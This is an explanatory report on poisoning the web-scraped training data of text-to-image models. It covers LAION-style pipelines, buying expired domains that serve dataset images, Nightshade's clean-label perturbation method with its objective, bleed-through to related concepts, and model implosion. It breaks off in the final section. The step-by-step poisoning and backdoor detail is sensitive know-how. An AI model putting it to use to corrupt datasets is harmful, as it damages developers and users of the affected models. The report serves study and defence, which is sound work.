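# Poisoning single concepts in the web-scale training data of text-to-image models

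## How image generators learn from scraped pictures, and where an attacker can reach them

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, DALL-E and Adobe Firefly. Such a model learns to associate words with visual features from a very large collection of image-caption pairs, in which each caption is supposed to describe its picture. Most of these pairs come from the public web, where anyone can post a picture, and nobody checks the pairs one by one.

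Data poisoning exploits that openness. An attacker places altered or mislabelled examples where developers are likely to collect them, and the developers train the fault into their own model. Researchers have studied such attacks on image classifiers for years. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report that about a hundred altered images can also corrupt what an image generator draws for a single word. Many researchers had assumed that generators were safe because a few bad pictures among hundreds of millions should make no difference.

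### From web page to training set

Suppose a personal blog includes a photograph of a dog. The page's code contains an image tag with the picture's address and, often, alt text, a short description that browsers show when the picture fails to load and that screen readers speak aloud. In this example, the alt text is "our dog running in the snow". Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web, copies around 3 billion pages in each of its roughly monthly snapshots, and it eventually copies this one.

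Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B, the best-known open collection made from these snapshots. They extracted the image tags that had alt text, downloaded the pictures, and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match, to remove poorly matched pairs, which cut around 90% of some 50 billion. They published a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions, but not the pictures themselves. Anyone training on LAION-5B therefore has to download the pictures again, possibly years after the list's makers first downloaded them.

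Newer pipelines are much more selective. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) started from 2.9 billion pairs, mostly from LAION and a similar collection named COYO, and ended with 103.8 million. The dog photograph would be kept only if it measured at least 512 by 512 pixels and an automatic scorer rated its visual appeal at 5.0 or higher. It would also have to pass several detectors for sexual content, show no likely watermark, come from a site that isn't on a blocklist of stock-photo sites, and not be a near-copy of a better picture. *Mage-Flow* (2026) kept more, about 1.3 billion pairs.

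Almost all of this filtering concerns quality, safety and duplication. Sabotage is a different problem because a malicious pair can look entirely plausible on its own, as *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned pairs, points out. Stricter filters can also make a model worse. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial on an early version of its model that added filtering rules on features such as aspect ratio and brightness. The model's score for rendering text inside pictures fell from 0.5243 to 0.1180, and the developers abandoned the rules.

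Many developers now also have a vision-language model (a captioner) write new captions for the images, which limits the effect of any text an attacker supplies. The captioners for *LLaDA-Image* (2026) received only the image, while the one for *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also received user tags and source descriptions where these existed.

### From training set to model

Most current generators are latent diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to save computing power. Even *HiDream-O1-Image*, which presents a model that works directly on pixels instead, calls latent diffusion the dominant design.

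Training begins with an image encoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), compressing the dog photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, called its features. If the encoder shrinks each side eightfold, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. A text encoder also turns the caption into numbers, with one vector for each word or word fragment.

The training program then adds random noise to the image features, and a large neural network has to predict that noise. Write z for the clean features, zₜ for the features after noise at step t, ε for the noise itself, c for the encoded caption and N for the network. Training adjusts the network to make the following error small, on average, over all pictures, noise samples and steps:

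‖ε − N(zₜ, t, c)‖²

The caption helps because it narrows down what lies under the noise. A network can clean up a blurred shape more accurately when the caption includes the word "dog".

Cross-attention connects the caption's words to regions of the picture. Each region supplies a query vector (Q), and each word supplies a key vector (K) and a value vector (V). The layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. It compares a region's query with every word's key, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the words' value vectors in those proportions. After training on enough captioned pictures of dogs, the regions that contain a dog give a high weight to "dog". To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the prompt in place of the caption. A decoder then converts the finished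 grid into pixels.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the two encoders normally stay fixed during training. For example, all the Stable Diffusion 1.x models use the same VAE. A poisoned picture therefore leaves the encoders unchanged and distorts the association between words and image features, which the network learns largely through cross-attention. Because the encoder is fixed and public, an attacker can also run a copy and check in advance which features a picture will produce.

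Developers commonly update a finished model on newly collected data because training from scratch is expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 in computing time, according to figures cited in *Nightshade*. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made by continued training. This both helps and hinders an attacker. The new batch is far smaller than the original set (100,000 pairs against roughly 600 million in the *Nightshade* experiments), so a fixed number of poisoned pairs makes up a larger share of it. However, the model has already learned the concept from many clean pictures, and the poisoned pairs have to override that.

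### What the attacker can and cannot do

Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a small number of image-text pairs to the training data, choosing both the picture and the text, and who has a copy of an open model such as Stable Diffusion for preparing them. The attacker has no access to the developer's training code, the model under attack or the service that runs it. Ding and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions, and an ordinary internet user could meet most of them. Assuming that the attacker can get pairs into the training data is generous, because nobody outside the company knows which sites a developer will scrape or when. Shan and colleagues themselves expect that much of the poison people release will never enter a training set.

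An attacker with these powers can prepare the pairs in two ways. In an example from Ding and colleagues, the attacker wants a model to draw chandeliers when someone asks for a bird. "Bird" is the poisoned concept and "chandelier" the destination concept. A dirty-label poison pairs a photograph of a chandelier with a caption about a bird. Visitors to the web page would rarely notice the mismatch, since browsers hide alt text as long as the picture loads, but a filter that compares pictures with captions has a good chance of catching it.

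A clean-label poison is harder to spot. The attacker starts with a real photograph of a bird and a truthful caption, then computes a perturbation, a pattern of small pixel changes that moves the picture's features close to those of a chandelier. People still see a correctly captioned bird, but the network, which works only with the encoder's output, receives chandelier-like features paired with the word "bird".

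Both methods can spoil everyday prompts, unlike backdoors, an older type of attack. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared five earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models and found that all five altered the training objective as well as the data. Three also altered the procedure for generating images. To carry out such an attack, someone must have access to the developer's training pipeline or distribute a tampered model.

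Pan and colleagues then tested an attack that changes only the training data. They stamped a fixed pattern onto pictures of other things, relabelled them "A photo of a garbage truck", and trained Stable Diffusion on a small image set in which these pictures made up 10%. When they prompted the model for a garbage truck, 54% of the results showed something else with the pattern on it, and another 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the pattern, although no real garbage truck in the training data had carried it. So an attacker can plant a visible mark without touching the training code. But poisoning 10% of a collection the size of MONET would take more than ten million pictures.

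Later attackers found triggers that work without tampering with the training procedure. Ding and colleagues mention one that uses long descriptive prompts to make a model produce copyrighted images.

### Getting pictures into a web-scale collection

The simplest method is to publish a picture and wait for a crawler to collect it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe a more dependable one. Datasets such as LAION list the web addresses of images, and the domains in those addresses expire if their owners stop paying for them. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which pictures it sends to the next person who downloads the dataset's images.

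"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten collections, including LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. Someone who spent $1,000 on these domains could have controlled at least 0.05% of the collection, or around 200,000 pictures. Controlling 0.01% would have cost no more than $60 a year. The buyer can replace the pictures but cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list. The list's makers ran their CLIP filter before publication, so a replacement picture is not checked unless the downloader runs the filter again.

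To see whether anyone still downloaded these collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each and recorded the requests, which their server answered only with error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, with at least ten a month for LAION-400M.

They tested poisoning on a private copy of the dataset. For each of ten object categories, such as "apple", they picked 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose pictures were hosted on domains they could buy for less than $1,000 in total. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated image and trained a model on the result. The attack succeeded if the model then labelled that image as the target object, which it did for six of the ten categories. Each category's poisoned pictures made up just 0.00025% of the data.

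This last figure comes from an attack on a CLIP-type model, which matches pictures with texts and cannot generate images. The attack was arguably easier too, because it only had to make the model misclassify one particular image that had appeared a thousand times in its training data under the wrong word. An attack on a generator has to change what it draws for every prompt containing "apple". The study is strong evidence that an outsider can cheaply get pictures into a web-scale collection, but it does not show how many poisoned pictures it would take to corrupt an image generator.

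To defend against this route, six of the collections, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. But even harmless resizing alters the hash. Of 2.9 million pictures from an older collection, Conceptual Captions 3M, that were still online, 1.8 million no longer matched the originals. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) instead stores the pictures themselves, which is possible because the works are out of copyright. Neither measure helps against someone who publishes a poisoned picture before the collection is made. Carlini and colleagues searched two collections for signs of real attacks through expired domains and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

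### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The CLIP score measures how well a picture and a text match. CLIP converts each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. For English pairs, Schuhmann and colleagues set the minimum at 0.28. In an invented example, a bird photograph and its caption score 0.31 and are kept, while a picture of a chandelier with the same caption scores 0.15 and is removed. Some papers use a rescaled version from *CLIPScore* (2021), which multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and turns negative values into zero, so 0.28 becomes 0.70. The score is less reliable for long captions. CLIP cuts texts off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Aubin and colleagues found that its scores for detailed captions agreed poorly with human judgement.

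The attack success rate is the share of generated images that fail to show the poisoned concept. If a researcher requests "a photo of a dog" 1,000 times and a classifier labels 840 of the results as something other than a dog, the rate is 84%. The clean models that Shan and colleagues tested scored up to 8%, because generators and classifiers both make mistakes. They also asked people to rate how accurately the prompt described each picture, and counted the two lowest of five ratings as successful attacks. The 60% that Carlini and colleagues reported is a share of targets, not of generated images.

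The important number for a defence is its false positive rate, the share of clean images that it wrongly flags as poisoned. At a rate of 2%, a detector would discard about two million good pictures from a collection of 100 million, perhaps to catch a few hundred bad ones. Whether curators accept such losses depends on the harm they want to prevent. Aubin and colleagues, for example, removed every image that at least one of their detectors for sexual content flagged, knowing that some were harmless.

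Researchers disagree about how to view these attacks. Shan and colleagues propose poisoning as a way for artists to deter companies that ignore requests not to scrape their work. Others see a commercial and legal threat, because the same techniques could insert logos or copyrighted pictures into a model's output. Still others regard the poisons as a nuisance that developers can find and remove.

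## The case that about a hundred images can corrupt a concept

Shan and colleagues, a group of six at the University of Chicago, posted *Nightshade* in October 2023 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. The paper introduces an attack of the same name. Earlier poisoning attacks typically worked only when poisoned samples made up nearly 20% of the training set. For a set of 600 million image-text pairs, that would be 120 million images, far more than any group of artists or saboteurs could place.

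The Chicago group argues that this calculation uses the wrong total. An attacker who wants to corrupt only the word "dog" competes only with the pairs that teach the model about dogs, which are a tiny part of the collection. The group also argues that an attacker can design each poisoned pair to have as much effect as many ordinary ones. They report that, with both advantages, fewer than a hundred pairs can corrupt a word in SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model.

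### How rarely any one concept appears

To measure how much clean data poison images must compete with, Shan and colleagues counted words in LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B chosen for visual appeal. Its 600 million captions contain 22,833 distinct English words, excluding strings that are not words, and the group treated the nouns as concepts. More than 92% of these concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the image-caption pairs, or fewer than 240,000, a pattern the group calls concept sparsity.

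Rare nouns could account for much of that figure, and an attacker gains little by poisoning a word that people rarely type. So the group also looked up ten words that Midjourney users often put in their prompts. On average, each appeared in 0.07% of captions, and six of the ten appeared in 0.04% or less. Six of the words are shown here.

| Concept | Captions containing the word | Captions containing it or a closely related word |
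|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% |
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

The right-hand column includes related concepts, because a model also learns about dogs from captions that mention puppies or terriers. Shan and colleagues converted every concept into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and treated two concepts as related if the distance between their vectors was below 4.8, a limit they took from measured distances between synonyms. Including related concepts raises the totals very unevenly, by about thirtyfold for "sculpture" and hardly at all for "anime". Even on this broader count, more than 92% of concepts each account for less than 0.2% of the pairs.

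Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, also found that most concepts are rare in training data, though they were studying why models do badly on unusual subjects rather than poisoning. They searched five training collections, including LAION-Aesthetics, for 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model also found the thing in the picture, which is stricter than a word count. Over two-thirds of the concepts they plotted occurred at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the collections.

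Two of their other findings help an attacker. First, concept frequencies were strongly correlated across four of the collections, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, although the collections differed greatly in size and in how their makers had selected the data. A word that is rare in an open collection is therefore probably rare in a company's private one too, as long as both come from the web. Second, in 14% of LAION-Aesthetics pairs, the concepts in the picture and the caption did not overlap. Some of the clean pairs that mention a concept therefore do not counteract the poison, since a model learns nothing useful about dogs from a caption that mentions a dog beside a picture without one.

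Concept sparsity reduces the number of opposing pairs an attacker faces from hundreds of millions to hundreds of thousands, or to tens of thousands for a word like "alien". But 240,000 pictures is still a lot more than a hundred, so the rest of the case has to come from experiments.

### The plain attack: a cat with a dog's caption

Shan and colleagues began with the crudest method, dirty-label poison. To turn "dog" into "cat", they paired captions that mention dogs with pictures of cats. They repeated this for 121 concepts, one at a time. Of these, 91 were everyday objects from COCO, a standard collection of photographs, and 30 were art styles such as cubism, impressionism and anime.

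They used four models. They trained one, a latent diffusion model, from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from the Conceptual Captions collection. The other three were trained versions of the open image generators Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd. They continued training these on 100,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetic, with the poison mixed in.

The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean pairs for each poisoned concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs produced an attack success rate of 77% according to a CLIP-based classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the rates were 92% and 98%. The 500 poisoned pairs in the first case make up 18% of that concept's training data, so the old figure of about a fifth is still roughly right when applied to one concept's data instead of the whole collection.

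The finished models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pairs. Yet the success rate reached 85% with 750 mislabelled pairs and passed 90% with 1,000. With 500 mislabelled pairs, SDXL's pictures changed only a little. With 1,000, SDXL produced something plainly catlike when asked for a dog, and something like a cow when asked for a car.

A thousand poisoned pairs can override nearly a million clean ones from the original data partly because the update contains so few clean pairs for the same concept. If the concept is as common in the update as in the original data, about 160 of the new clean pairs concern it, and the poisoned pairs outnumber them six to one. The experiment shows that a model can lose an old association quickly when the latest data contradict it. A larger update would contain more clean dog pairs, so the doses in this section apply to updates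 of roughly this size.

Styles were easier to corrupt than objects. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a style shows in the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it. If they are right, every region of a mislabelled cubist painting helps corrupt the concept, whereas much of a mislabelled cat photograph is background, such as grass or a sofa.

A thousand pairs in an update of 100,000 is about 1%, a tenth of the share that Pan and colleagues used.

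Shawn Shan, the paper's lead author, told Keegan (2023, *Meet Nightshade*) that such mislabelled pairs are "fairly easy to remove". They are also impractical for artists, because someone who wants to protect pictures of dogs has to publish pictures of dogs and cannot replace a portfolio with mislabelled cats.

### How Nightshade builds a poisoned dog

Nightshade is a clean-label attack designed to solve both problems and to need fewer pictures. Suppose again that the poisoned concept is "dog" and the destination concept is "cat". The attacker starts with many ordinary captioned dog pictures and a copy of an open image generator.

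Nightshade starts by selecting captions that are mostly about the target concept. Web captions that contain the word "dog" vary greatly in how much they are about dogs. To take two invented examples, "A brown dog sitting on the grass" is mostly about the dog, while "our kitchen on the morning the dog got into the flour" is mostly about other things, and a model that trains on it will spread what it learns across kitchens, mornings and flour. Nightshade's software runs every caption and the bare word "dog" through the text encoder, then ranks the captions by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the word's vector. It keeps the 5,000 closest and draws the number it needs from these at random. The random draw makes it harder for a defender to reproduce the list.

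Next the attacker needs pictures of the destination concept, which the paper calls anchor images. The attacker makes them by prompting the open generator for "a photo of a cat" once for each poisoned pair, or for a painting in the destination style if the concept is a style. Generated cats work better than photographs because they tend to be typical cats, centered in the frame with little else around them. They also reflect what this kind of model has already learned to connect with the word "cat".

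The last step joins the two. Each selected caption still has its original, truthful dog picture. The software assigns that picture one anchor image and searches for a perturbation that moves the dog's features towards those of the generated cat. Write x for the dog picture, xᵃ for the anchor image, δ for the perturbation and F for the image encoder. The search looks for the δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

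The left-hand term is the squared distance between the features of the altered dog and those of the cat. With this term alone, the search would replace the dog with a cat. The right-hand term prevents this using LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's internal responses to the two pictures, which matches human judgements better than comparing them pixel by pixel. Here it compares the dog picture before and after the change, and identical pictures score zero.

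Shan and colleagues set the limit p at 0.07. While the score stays below 0.07, the right-hand term is zero and the search can change the pixels without penalty. If a change raises the score to 0.09, the excess of 0.02 is multiplied by a weight α and added to the total, so the change is worthwhile only if the gain in features outweighs this penalty.

Such a small change to a picture can move its features so far partly because the encoder compresses the picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and the encoder used in Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2 reduces them to 16,384. The search thus has 48 adjustable values for every feature. It can spread many changes across the picture, each too faint to notice, and choose them so that their effects on the features add up.

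How catlike the altered dog becomes depends on which network processes the picture. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined pictures treated with Nightshade and with Glaze, an earlier tool from the Chicago group that disguises an artist's style. They found that the treated pictures still grouped by subject, with smaller shifts inside those groups that depended on the treatment. They concluded that the tools work by "structured feature-level deformation rather than semantic dislocation". However, they studied the features inside a network built to detect and remove such perturbations, while Nightshade targets the image encoder of a generator. A perturbation can succeed against that encoder even if another network still groups the picture with the dogs.

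### Why a few consistent pairs outweigh many varied ones

Shan and colleagues attribute the strength of their attack, Nightshade, to the consistency of its image-caption pairs. Clean pictures of dogs show puppies, greyhounds, cartoon dogs and dogs half hidden behind a sofa, and their captions mention owners, beaches and birthdays. Each clean pair changes the model a little, and much of that change is unrelated to the change from the next pair. Nightshade's pairs all have captions close to the plain word "dog" and image features close to those of a typical cat, so each one changes the model in nearly the same direction.

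An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose that every training pair pushes the meaning of "dog" by one unit, but that on average only a tenth of a clean pair's push goes towards a typical dog, while the rest goes into details that differ from pair to pair. Five hundred clean pairs then contribute about 50 units towards a typical dog. If nine-tenths of a poisoned pair's push goes towards a typical cat, 56 poisoned pairs are enough to match them. The real proportions are unknown and surely differ between concepts, but the attacker puts so much effort into choosing captions and anchors because raising the useful share of each push reduces the number of pairs required.

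Continued training also helps the attacker because the size of each correction to the network depends on how wrong its prediction was. A finished model already predicts ordinary dog pictures well, and its remaining errors on them are mostly random and tend to cancel out over many pairs. On a poisoned pair, the model predicts a dog's features from the caption but the image shows a cat, so the prediction is wrong in the same way every time. These corrections accumulate until the model begins to predict a cat from the word "dog".

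### What the poisoned models draw

In tests of Nightshade, 50 poisoned pairs produced a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. The plain attack needed 750 pairs to reach a comparable level on the finished models. Carefully designing the pairs therefore reduced the number needed by a factor of roughly four to fifteen, depending on the target success rate.

The pictures change gradually as poisoned samples are added. When the group poisoned "dog" in Stable Diffusion, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the dogs looked distorted after 50 samples, were more cat than dog after 100, and had virtually no doglike features after 300. Poisoning other concepts similarly turned hats into cakes, handbags into toasters, and cubist paintings into anime.

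Even when an attack has a success rate of 80%, many of the remaining 20% of the pictures are flawed. The classifier only picks which of the 121 concepts a picture most resembles, so a dog with six legs still counts as a dog. When Shan and colleagues asked their 185 human raters about pictures that did show the right concept, the raters judged only 40% usable at a dose of 25 poisoned pairs, and 20% at a dose of 50. So a dose too small to replace a concept can still ruin many of the pictures that show it. That may be enough for anyone who wants to make scraped data costly to use, but an attacker who needs a particular picture to appear has to use a higher dose.

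The success rate is also weak evidence of what replaces the dog, since a cat, a toaster and a brown smear all affect the score equally. Most of the evidence that the destination concept takes over comes from the example pictures, which are convincing for the concepts they show but are only a selection.

When Shan and colleagues attacked objects of differing rarity, the rarer ones were easier to corrupt. The success rate followed the count that includes related words more closely than the count of the word alone. This link between frequency and damage is probably the best direct support for the first half of their case. It also means that "about a hundred" is a typical figure, and that common subjects with many related words will tend to need more images.

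#### Longer prompts and the inside of the model

People rarely type a single word into an image generator, so an attack that worked only on "a dog" would have little practical effect. The group tested the poisoned concepts in types of prompt taken from research on personalising image models. Some prompts moved the subject to a new setting, such as the Amazon rainforest. Others asked for a view from behind, the style of Van Gogh, or a change of colour. The attack succeeded 89% to 91% of the time across these types, practically the same as for the bare concept. The poison affects what the model associates with the word, whatever else the prompt contains.

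The cross-attention maps, which show the regions of the picture that respond most strongly to each word in a prompt, support this reading. In a clean model, the map for "hat" highlights a hat-shaped area. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "hat" with "banana" as its destination, the highlighted area was shaped like a banana. When they poisoned "handbag" with "fork", the map for "handbag" showed a fork. The text encoder stays fixed, so the change was in the network's response to the word.

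In the main tests, the group computed the perturbations with the image encoder of the model they were attacking or of its clean predecessor. If a company keeps its encoder secret, the attacker has to use a substitute, which generally weakens the poison somewhat.

### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Shan and colleagues found that the damage from poisoning a concept spreads to words the attacker didn't target, an effect they call bleed-through. A user who finds that "dog" no longer works may therefore not be able to avoid the poison by trying "puppy" or "husky" instead.

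They poisoned concepts in SDXL and then prompted the model with other concepts at increasing distances from the poisoned one. Distance is again measured between text-encoder vectors, on the same scale where 4.8 was the limit for closely related words. The percentages are attack success rates according to the CLIP classifier.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pairs | 200 pairs | 300 pairs |
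|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With a hundred poisoned pairs, the five nearest concepts fail nearly as often as the target, and the next thirteen fail more than two-thirds of the time. The effect falls off steeply beyond a distance of 6. The 5% in the bottom row doesn't indicate damage, since clean models score up to 8% on the same measure. Adding more poisoned pairs mainly increases the number of other concepts affected. Going from 200 to 300 pairs raises the target's failure rate by only one percentage point, but raises that of the 52 concepts in the fourth row from 36% to 55%.

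The poison spreads to related words because of how cross-attention works. The network multiplies the text encoder's output for each word by learned matrices to get that word's key and value vectors. The encoder gives "dog" and "puppy" similar vectors, so their keys and values are also similar, and training that changes the response to one usually changes the response to the other. Ordinary learning depends on the same property, which lets a model that has seen few pictures of huskies draw a passable one from what it has learned about dogs in general.

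Bleed-through also affects artists' names. After the group poisoned the style "fantasy art", the model failed on prompts that don't contain those words, including "a dragon", "a castle in the Lord of the Rings" and "a painting by Michael Whelan", an American illustrator known for his fantasy covers. Prompts unrelated to fantasy changed little. Anyone who poisons a genre can therefore disrupt imitations of the artists who work in it, including artists who took no part and may not have wanted to. When an attacker poisons many concepts together, the overlapping damage can cause the model to fail generally.

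Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later reported the same kind of spread in a different attack in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, a USENIX Security paper written mainly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. They wanted Stable Diffusion 2 to respond to "a photo of a cat" with a particular unrelated image and to behave normally otherwise. They considered the spread a defect because the owner is more likely to notice a model that also fails on dogs.

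Wu and colleagues trained the model on 20 poisoned pairs and then prompted it for a cat, a dog, a truck and an airplane. All four prompts produced pictures that resembled the planted image. To find out why, they measured how similarly the clean model depicts these concepts. They used it to generate 100 pictures for each prompt, converted the pictures into vectors, and averaged the similarity between the pictures of one concept and those of another. The damage was weaker for concepts whose pictures were less similar to those of the poisoned concept, whether that was "cat" or "dog".

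The agreement is useful because the two groups measured closeness differently. Shan and colleagues compared words, while Wu and colleagues compared the images a model generates from those words. Comparing images may better explain a case like Michael Whelan, whose name has little in common with the phrase "fantasy art" although his paintings look like the genre.

Poisoning one concept left distant concepts unharmed in the Chicago tests, but when Wu and colleagues poisoned "cat", it clearly affected trucks and airplanes. The most likely reason is the training data. Wu and colleagues' attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, and in the basic attack the model trained for 40 rounds on only the poisoned pairs. In the Chicago tests, the model trained on 100,000 mostly clean pairs, which continued to give it correct examples of other concepts, such as trucks.

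A further experiment by Wu and colleagues fits that explanation. They added one clean, correctly captioned picture of a dog to the 20 pairs that poisoned "cat". In their setting, this was enough to undo most of the visible spread to other concepts. The model again drew dogs when asked for dogs, and trucks and airplanes recovered as well. The attack on "cat" still worked, although it became slightly weaker.

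Bleed-through is not always so easy to cure. One clean pair among 21 is nearly 5% of the training data, and the poisoned pairs in that experiment were not built to Nightshade's design. In the Chicago models, poisoning badly damaged neighbouring concepts even though the updates must have included clean pictures of many of them. The two studies suggest that clean data protects distant concepts well but closely related ones poorly. A developer who discovers that "dog" has failed should therefore also check "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", and would need clean pictures of all of them to repair the model.

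## What happens when hundreds of concepts are poisoned at once

A popular image generator could attract many independent attackers, each poisoning a different word. A few attacks can coexist. Shan and colleagues poisoned two concepts in one model with 100 pairs each, so that prompts for "dog" produced cats and prompts for "fantasy art" produced impressionist images. A prompt containing both produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. The poisons are composable, meaning each keeps its effect when one prompt triggers several.

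When attackers poison hundreds of concepts, the model starts to fail on words that nobody targeted. Researchers call this model implosion.

### How SDXL degraded

Shan and colleagues chose nouns at random and, for each one, added 100 Nightshade pairs to the data used to update SDXL. They then used 20,000 COCO captions as prompts and evaluated the resulting pictures by CLIP score and Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID measures image quality by comparing the features of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower values are better.

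| Model | Poisoned concepts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse than an image generator several years older. With 500 to 1,000, it produced what looked like random noise even for the prompts "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which had been poisoned.

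Five hundred concepts with 100 pairs each make 50,000 poisoned pairs. The paper gives the clean part of the update as 100,000 pairs in its main text and 50,000 in its appendix, so the poison made up a third or a half of the training data. The group's smaller model, trained from scratch on a million clean pairs, degraded less with 500 poisoned concepts. Its CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.24 and its FID rose from 17.2 to 36.1. However, at 100 pairs per concept, poison made up only about 5% of its training data.

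Shan and colleagues tentatively explained this by suggesting that many separate poisons could damage the coarse features that all concepts share. A diffusion model forms coarse features first, such as a medium-sized animal, and later adds the details that make it a dog. The group also suspected that mismatched pairs make the link between words and pictures harder to learn. Ding and colleagues, from the same laboratory, built a theory on that idea.

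### A measure of how hard the data are to learn

Ding and colleagues treat cross-attention as a matching problem between two graphs. In the text graph, each point is a caption, and each link records how similar two captions are. The image graph is built the same way from pictures. The model is trained to match each caption to its picture, using the image-caption pairs as examples. This is a large simplification, since the graphs leave out the many layers and denoising steps of real cross-attention.

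Two principles guide the matching. A caption should lie close to its own picture, and similar captions should have similar pictures. Alignment Difficulty (AD) measures how badly a training set violates both. For N pairs, each with a picture x and a caption y, it is

AD = (α/N) · Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σᵢₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

D is the cosine distance between CLIP vectors, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The first sum, called the feature term, is the average distance between a picture and its caption. The second, the structure term, compares the distance between two pictures with the distance between their captions, for every two picture-caption pairs. The weight α is 0.8, which worked well in earlier research on graph matching.

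A photograph of a chandelier with a caption about a bird raises the feature term because the image and caption are far apart. It also raises the structure term, because the caption resembles other bird captions while the photograph looks nothing like their pictures. In the clean data that Ding and colleagues used, the two terms averaged 0.514 and 0.149, which gives an AD of 0.8 × 0.514 + 0.2 × 0.149 = 0.441.

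Poisoning one concept hardly changes this number. If poisoned pairs make up 1% of the data, the feature term can add at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The structure term adds far less because its change also depends on the small share of the data about the two concepts involved.

An attack can succeed even when the AD barely changes. On this theory, the poisoned data are then about as easy to learn as clean data, so the model learns the false association well. Ding and colleagues tested this on five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a different concept poisoned at a share of 1%. The AD was 0.444. Only 11.6% of the pictures for the poisoned word matched it, although they looked as attractive as before. For unpoisoned words, 83.2% matched, compared with 90% for a model updated on clean data.

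### What the theorem proves

The theorem holds that, when concepts are well separated, there is a way of poisoning the data such that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof uses a simplified world. All distances are either 0 or 1, every concept has the same number of pairs, n, and the attacker replaces m of them in each poisoned concept. Each poisoned concept has a different destination. Clean data then have an AD of zero, and with C poisoned concepts the AD is at least

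C · [αm/N + 4(1 − α)m(n − m)/N²]

With 40 poisoned pairs per concept in a set of 50,000, the first part is 0.00064 per concept, or 0.32 for 500 concepts. If each concept has 100 pairs, the second part adds about a thousandth as much.

In this formula, mC/N is the poison's share of the whole training set. Poisoning more concepts therefore always means more poison, and the theorem can't separate the two effects. For example, 250 concepts with 80 poisoned pairs each would have the same feature term as 500 concepts with 40 each.

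Ding and colleagues conjecture that a high enough AD breaks a model, because beyond some level of difficulty no practical model can learn all the associations in the data. Suppose captions about birds accompany pictures of both birds and chandeliers, captions about chandeliers accompany pictures of both chandeliers and hats, and so on through hundreds of words. The model would then learn a weighted average of the pictures tied to each word, and an average of a bird, a chandelier and a hat may not resemble any object. The theory doesn't predict the threshold, which Ding and colleagues expect to vary with the model, and they warn against comparing AD values from different datasets.

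### The test on Stable Diffusion

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs, including 40 poisoned pairs for each of up to 500 common nouns. They asked the updated model for pictures of 1,000 concepts, half of them from outside the pool of poisoned nouns. Their main measure, model utility, is the share of pictures that both match the prompt (a CLIP score above 0.236) and look good (an automatic aesthetic score above 6.5).

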